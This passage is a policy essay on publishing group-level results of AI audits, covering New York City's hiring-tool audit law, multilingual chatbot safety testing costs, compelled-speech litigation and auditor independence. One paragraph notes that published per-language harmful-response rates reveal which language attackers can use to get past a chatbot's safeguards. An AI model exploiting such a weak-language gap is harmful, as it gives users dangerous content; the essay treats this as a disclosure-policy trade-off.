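Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. In this example, the ratio is 0.86 both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Black women fall below 0.8, which is visible only when results are broken down by race and sex together.

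The auditor could leave out the ratio for Native American women, because they make up less than 2% of the data. With 15 people, the ratio would be very uncertain anyway. But a percentage is a poor way to set a minimum group size. In an audit of a million applicants, a group of 15,000 would also fall below 2%, although the auditor could measure its selection rate to within one percentage point. In an audit of 100 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of two.

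Unlike the face recognition tests, the audit doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each are qualified. If the tool selects the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women, its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though it rejected every qualified woman. An accurate tool can also have a low ratio, if one group of applicants was less qualified for that job. To measure accuracy, an auditor would need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, which employers rarely find out.

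The list of groups also leaves out age and disability, so an audit under the city's law could find no problem with a system that automatically rejects older applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the first US settlement over bias in a hiring algorithm, in 2023, concerned such a system.

The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix anything. Its supporters expected publication to work indirectly, by letting applicants avoid biased employers and making employers fear lawsuits.

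### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* tested whether applicants could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants about the tools. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

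The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have hidden a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Most of the sampled employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not be typical of the city.

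Nearly all the published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The researchers suspect that employers with worse results kept them private. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some thought that many or most tools on the market would fall below 0.8. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

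An employer could rationally decide to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and posting a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence for one. This is a serious flaw in a rule that relies on publication, because the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to comply.

The audits that employers did publish were of limited use. Auditors had used the 2% rule to leave out a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Several employers had posted the same vendor report, since the city allows them to combine data from different users of one tool, which can hide a problem at a single employer. None of the reports explained the ratios well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and none could show whether a human recruiter would have been fairer.

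Some employers responded by using the tools less, and one told the researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found the same reaction among other employers, and found only about 25 companies with published audits more than a year after the law took effect. Whether this reduced discrimination depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

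### Enforcement since 2023

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants usually cannot tell that software rejected them or whether the law covers that software, so complaints are a weak basis for enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

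According to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had received two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators sent only three to the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The companies had not changed between the two reviews, so the difference must come from how carefully each team looked or how strictly it read the law.

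According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more reviews that don't wait for a complaint. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, which makes action on hiring tools more likely but not guaranteed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

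Better enforcement would probably lead more employers to post audits, but it would not make the audits easier to compare, because that depends on how the law is designed.

### Whether outsiders can compare the results

| | NIST's tests | UK police tests | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | A government agency | The national measurement institute, for the Home Office | An auditor hired by the employer |
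| Data | Government photographs, the same for each algorithm in a test | Volunteers and custody photographs, the same for both algorithms | The employer's applicants, or data combined by the vendor |
| Measure | False and missed matches | False and missed matches | Selection rates |
| Publication | By NIST, for algorithms that developers submit | By the Home Office, more than a year after police chiefs knew of the bias | By each employer, as the law requires |
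| Ease of comparison | One public table | Two detailed reports, without the setting the police use | No central collection, and different applicants in each audit |

Of the three, only New York's law requires companies to publish results, yet those results are the hardest to find, so a legal duty is evidently not enough to make them accessible. But the face recognition tests depend on developers submitting their products or on a government deciding to release a report, and in the British case a public body withheld an awkward result for a long time.

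*Null Compliance* recommends that employers send audits in a standard format to a common repository, and that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. Both changes would help outsiders find the audits and recognise when one is missing, but they would not make two tools directly comparable. A bank and a supermarket attract different applicants, so the same software could have an impact ratio of 0.9 at one and 0.7 at the other.

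The city would need something closer to NIST's method to compare the tools themselves, with an independent tester giving every vendor's software the same set of applications. The tester could include pairs of CVs that differ only in details suggesting race or sex, and could also measure accuracy by having experts judge in advance which candidates are qualified. The duty would fall on vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction, so a state or national government might have to impose it. Employers would still need to report their own applicants' outcomes, because a tool that scores the test CVs fairly can produce very different results once an employer chooses the job criteria and the cut-off score.

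## Who should see the results, and the objections to compulsory publication

New York City gave job applicants a right to see audit results, but few of them could find those results. British police chiefs knew that a search tool was biased for more than a year before the public did. Advocates, companies and policy researchers disagree about who should get such results. Some want companies to publish everything, some would give the details only to a regulator or leave them with the company, and others oppose any duty to test.

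### Four positions

Bhatia and colleagues argue that companies should publish "the details and specific data from the evaluations" at regular intervals. They work at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the National Law University Delhi and George Washington University. They accept that a company may choose which of its failings to fix, but argue that unless it publishes this data, the communities that help it test its systems in their language can't hold it to account. They do not propose a particular law.

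Some critics of regulation also favour disclosure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank sceptical of Europe's technology laws, objects to rules that prescribe how platforms moderate posts, because they limit users' speech. Its paper *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* supports rules that make platforms explain what they already do instead. The paper is about social media, but the same reasoning would favour publishing a chatbot's error rates over setting a legal maximum for them.

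A second group would give the details to a trusted body and a summary to everyone else. The EU AI Act partly works this way, since authorities can demand accuracy figures by group that the public may never see. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) quotes Ben Wagner and colleagues, who want "auditing intermediaries" to check online platforms' data and pass a smaller, verified set to regulators and the public. They argue that this would protect privacy and keep regulators within their mandate. The European think tank interface also supports outside testing of AI models in a setting that protects commercially sensitive details.

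The third position is to require assessment but leave publication to the developer. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants federal law to require impact assessments, in which a company examines and records a system's risks, for high-risk uses of AI. But in 2024 it told the US government that test results "should be protected from disclosure". In later comments, it criticised a NIST outline for treating all of a system's documentation as suitable for the public, when different readers need different information.

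Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes state mandates altogether. In September 2025 he asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state efforts to tackle "algorithmic bias" through audits or impact assessments, according to R Street's *Testimony in Review*. He argues that the United States needs a light national framework to keep its technological lead. He wants a working group led by NIST and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to handle other conflicts between state and federal policy.

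Under the first position, a Yoruba speaker using a health chatbot could look up its rate of harmful responses in Yoruba. Under the second, the regulator would know the rate, and the speaker might read that the chatbot met the standard in 22 of 24 languages. Under the third, the company would know the rate and could keep it private. Under the fourth, the company might never run the test. The last two positions rely on customer pressure to make companies test and publish, but Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports low scores, which suggests that this pressure is weak.

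### What a test in 24 languages costs

No standard price exists for a multilingual safety test, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a company tests a chatbot in the EU's 24 official languages, with 460 harmful requests in each to measure a rate near 5% to within two percentage points, and 460 harmless ones to measure over-refusal. Assume also that:

- writing a request in English takes 15 minutes, while in each other language one person translates it in 10 minutes and another checks it in 5
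- two people mark every answer, at 5 minutes each
- labour costs $50 an hour, including supervision

Each request then takes 25 minutes of work in any language:

24 × 920 × 25 minutes = 9,200 hours, or $460,000

Running the chatbot adds only about $1,100 at five cents an answer, so nearly all the money goes to paying people. The table shows how the total cost changes with the design of the test.

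| Design | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New requests, all 24 languages in full | 9,200 | $460,000 |
| New requests, five languages in full and 200 requests in each of the other 19 | 3,500 | $175,000 |
| A later model, with the same requests in all 24 languages | 3,680 | $184,000 |
| The same, but people mark only 200 answers per language and a model judge marks the rest | 800 | $40,000 |

The last design is less precise, especially in languages where the judge often misses harmful answers. If the reviewers must be doctors paid $150 an hour, the first design costs about $1.4 million.

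The most expensive of these tests would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue less than 0.02% of that revenue. The $460,000 test would cost a company with $2 million in revenue 23%. Legislators often exempt small companies for this reason. California's climate disclosure law, for example, covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). But a ten-person company can sell a hiring tool that screens a million applicants, so the number of people a system affects would be a better threshold than revenue.

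Small developers could also share the work. Writing and translating the requests accounts for $276,000 of the first design's cost. If ten developers split that amount and each used the cheapest marking method, each would pay about $68,000. A public body could hold the requests and run the test for all the developers, which would also stop the requests from leaking. Large companies could fund this through a levy, much as very large platforms already pay yearly supervisory fees under the Digital Services Act. interface suggests that the EU and its member states use grants and competitions to build a market for outside testing, and consider expanding governments' own capacity to test.

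### Training to the test and dropping languages

A company that has to report results for Hindi and Yoruba will probably spend more on both. That is a success unless the company neglects Igbo to do so or trains its model on the test questions. *Saving Face* found smaller gaps on publicly audited tasks, which suggests that companies concentrate on what outsiders measure.

A tester can detect whether a model was trained on the test questions by keeping some of them secret. Suppose a model answers 94% of 400 published Yoruba questions correctly, but only 83% of 400 secret ones of the same kind and difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for that 11-point difference extends about four points either side, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It is harder to detect whether a company is neglecting languages that aren't reported, but adding a randomly chosen language each year makes neglecting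 them riskier for the company.

Companies can also comply in ways that reveal little. ITIF analysed entries from one day in July 2024 in the EU's database of moderation decisions and found that many platforms had given "scope of platform service" as their reason. That phrase can cover nudity, prohibited goods or a post in an unsupported language. A row for "other languages" in a table of AI results could be just as uninformative, so a rule would have to limit what companies can put in it.

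It is harder to stop a company from dropping a language. SB 53 makes developers publish a list of the languages their models support. If California required a published result for each one, a developer could remove Yoruba from the list while its model kept answering in Yoruba. A rule can prevent this by covering every widely spoken language in which the product answers, whatever the company says it supports. The company could still make the product refuse to answer in Yoruba. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous product, but people who speak only Yoruba would lose a product that might have been better than nothing. The risk of withdrawal is real, since some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools after the city began to require audits. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving companies time to improve a poor result before penalizing them.

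### Security and trade secrets

If a public table shows that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in most languages and 15% in one, people who want harmful answers know which language to use. They do not need to speak it, because they can use machine translation. In its comments on the NIST outline, BSA warned that some published information could undermine the security of a model or dataset.

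Secrecy gives only limited protection, because determined attackers can find the weak language by trial and error. It also leaves parents, clinics and other users of that language unaware that they should be careful. The best policy depends on the type of harm. Results on medical accuracy and over-refusal don't help attackers, so nothing is lost by publishing them immediately. Results of tests about weapons or cyberattacks could go to the regulator immediately and to the public after a delay.

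Security researchers who find a flaw in software often do something similar. They tell the maker first, give it a fixed period to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publish. This works less well for AI models, because leading developers now release new versions every few months, and by the time the table is published it might describe a model that few people still use. In the meantime, the regulator could publish a count without names, for example that two of 24 languages had a harmful response rate above 5%. The regulator should also set the publication date, since a developer could otherwise keep claiming that its fix was not ready.

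Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding group results. A harmful response rate shows how well a product works, and a competitor can measure that by buying the product. The test questions and training data are more plausible secrets, but a company can publish its results without revealing either.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

The gap between two groups can shrink because the better-served group gets worse results. Suppose a company is choosing between two updates to its chatbot:

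| | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Yoruba | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Update A | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Update B | 97% | 84% | 13 points |

A rule that limited the gap to ten points would block update B, which is better for both groups, and allow only update A, which helps nobody and gives English speakers worse answers. An update can make results worse for some groups by accident as well as by design, since Metzger and colleagues found that some speech recognisers performed worse elsewhere as a trade-off for covering more languages.

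A company should therefore report each group's result as well as the gap, for both the current and previous versions. A regulator could then treat a narrower gap as an improvement only if no group's result had fallen by more than chance would explain. But this condition does not suit tools that share out a fixed number of places. If a hiring tool selects 100 people for interview, one group can gain places only if another loses them, and that may be fair if the group losing places previously had an unjustified advantage.

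### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires companies to publish results could therefore fail in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
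|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

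Laws rarely survive the first test and usually survive the third, so the choice of test often decides the case.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to AB 587, a state law that required large social media companies to report disaggregated figures. Twice a year, the companies had to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category, broken down by features such as the type of post and whether people or software had flagged it. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day.

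In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), California argued that its law was only a transparency measure. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, asked "transparency into what?" A company that says whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is giving an opinion on a political dispute, so the court did not regard the reports as commercial speech. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against the requirement to report definitions and the statistics that depended on them. It did not decide on the rest of the reporting duty, which included a list of languages in which a platform offers menus but not its terms of service.

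The judges objected to the contested categories, and their reasoning did not depend on the breakdown itself. A word error rate by language should therefore be easier to defend than a harmful response rate, because people can check a transcript against a recording, whereas someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite another case, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked reports on risks to children because companies would have had to give opinions about harmful content. They also note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, two chemicals whose risks scientists dispute. A developer could similarly argue that experts disagree about whether a translated test measures safety in Yoruba.

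An early AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law temporarily. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models. That would also be a good argument for publishing test results. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* review, which is easier for the state to satisfy, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI has appealed.

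The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws, and in November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated these figures as factual information that matters to investors. The court held that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional. Companies would have had to report emissions by suppliers and customers, using other firms' data or estimates. They would also have had to report climate-related financial risks, which Morrison Foerster says would have required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

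A developer's measured error rate for Yoruba is like a company's figure for its own emissions. An estimate of how well every customer's version of the chatbot works in Yoruba is more like a figure for a supplier's emissions, and an essay on the risk of discrimination is more like the climate risk report. The analogy is imperfect because emissions figures are for investors and error rates are mainly for customers, though Judge Bernal's reasoning covers customers. Neither the AI ruling nor the climate ruling is final.

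Evidence also mattered in the climate case, where the court relied on studies that found emissions fell by 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. The court rejected California's claim that the laws would prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies talking about climate change routinely misled people. A legislature that wants to require companies to publish results by language would be wise to document false or inflated claims about supported languages, and cases in which publication led to better products. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* is useful evidence that products improve after publication, though it does not prove that publication caused the improvement.

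Rules about race and sex also face constitutional challenges. In its suit against Colorado's 2024 AI law, xAI called the law's disclosure demands compelled speech, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the state violates equal protection if it makes companies prevent unintended differences between groups defined by race or sex. Colorado has since replaced the law. The equal protection argument would threaten a rule that limits gaps between groups more than one that only requires companies to publish results, because publishing results doesn't make a company change how its system treats anyone.

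A government can largely avoid the problem of compelled speech by testing products itself and publishing the results. In the climate case, the court listed the state's own estimates among the less burdensome alternatives to making companies report other firms' emissions.

### Who checks the figures

Publication does not guarantee that the figures are right. Zornetta studied audits of nineteen very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act and found significant discrepancies in how these services met their transparency duties. A regulator can rely on the company's own figures, an outside auditor or a public testing body, and each option requires a different kind of access.

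| | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own figures | None to publish them, but checking them takes the requests, answers, marks and counts | The company chooses the test and marks it |
| Independent audit | The same records, plus staff and internal systems, under a duty of confidentiality | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Test by a public body | The product as users get it, with permission to send harmful requests, and early access for tests before release | It depends on public money and political support |

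An auditor can check a company's marking fairly quickly. Suppose a company reports harmful answers to 9 of 460 requests in Yoruba, or 2%. The auditor picks 150 of the other 451 answers at random and has a Yoruba speaker mark them again, which takes about 12 hours at 5 minutes each. If none is harmful, probably no more than about 2% of the 451 are, so the true rate on this test is at most about 4%. If 15 are harmful, the true rate is closer to 12%. The auditor also needs to send some new requests, because marking the old answers again cannot show whether the company chose easy requests.

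Auditors have their own conflicts of interest. The Digital Services Act gives them access to a platform's data and premises and restricts long relationships with one client, but the platform commissions and pays for the audit. In 2023 BSA objected that no professional body governs AI auditors, and that companies can pick an auditor whose methods and scope suit them. These are good reasons to distrust many current audits, but they don't support relying on internal assessments, where the conflict of interest is greater. A regulator could appoint the auditor, rather than letting the company choose, and charge the company for the audit.

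In October 2026 the EU's AI Office reported on a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The system is for tests of severe risks, but a regulator could use the same criteria to decide who sees results broken down by language or group.

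Independent assessors can still use bad tests. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise, but warns that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to. "Third-party tested" can also mean different things. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who examine a developer's safety conclusions using other methods from those who supply skills or staff the developer lacks. Both can be useful, but only the first group checks the developer's claims, so a report should state which kind of work the outsider did.

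A public body can test a product on sale through ordinary accounts, without seeing the company's code or training data. It should stay anonymous where it can, because a company that recognised the tester's accounts could treat them better than its customers' accounts. But a company may suspend accounts that send hundreds of harmful requests, and academic testers also risk legal threats. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to penalise good-faith research, as many already do for people who look for security flaws. Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton also called for legal protection and standard evaluation practices, according to Princeton CITP.

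Public testers can face political pressure. A government that objects to collecting data on race might stop testing by race, and one that uses a product may prefer not to publish a bad result. A law could reduce both risks by setting in advance which groups are tested and when results are published, and by letting universities and campaign groups run the same tests.
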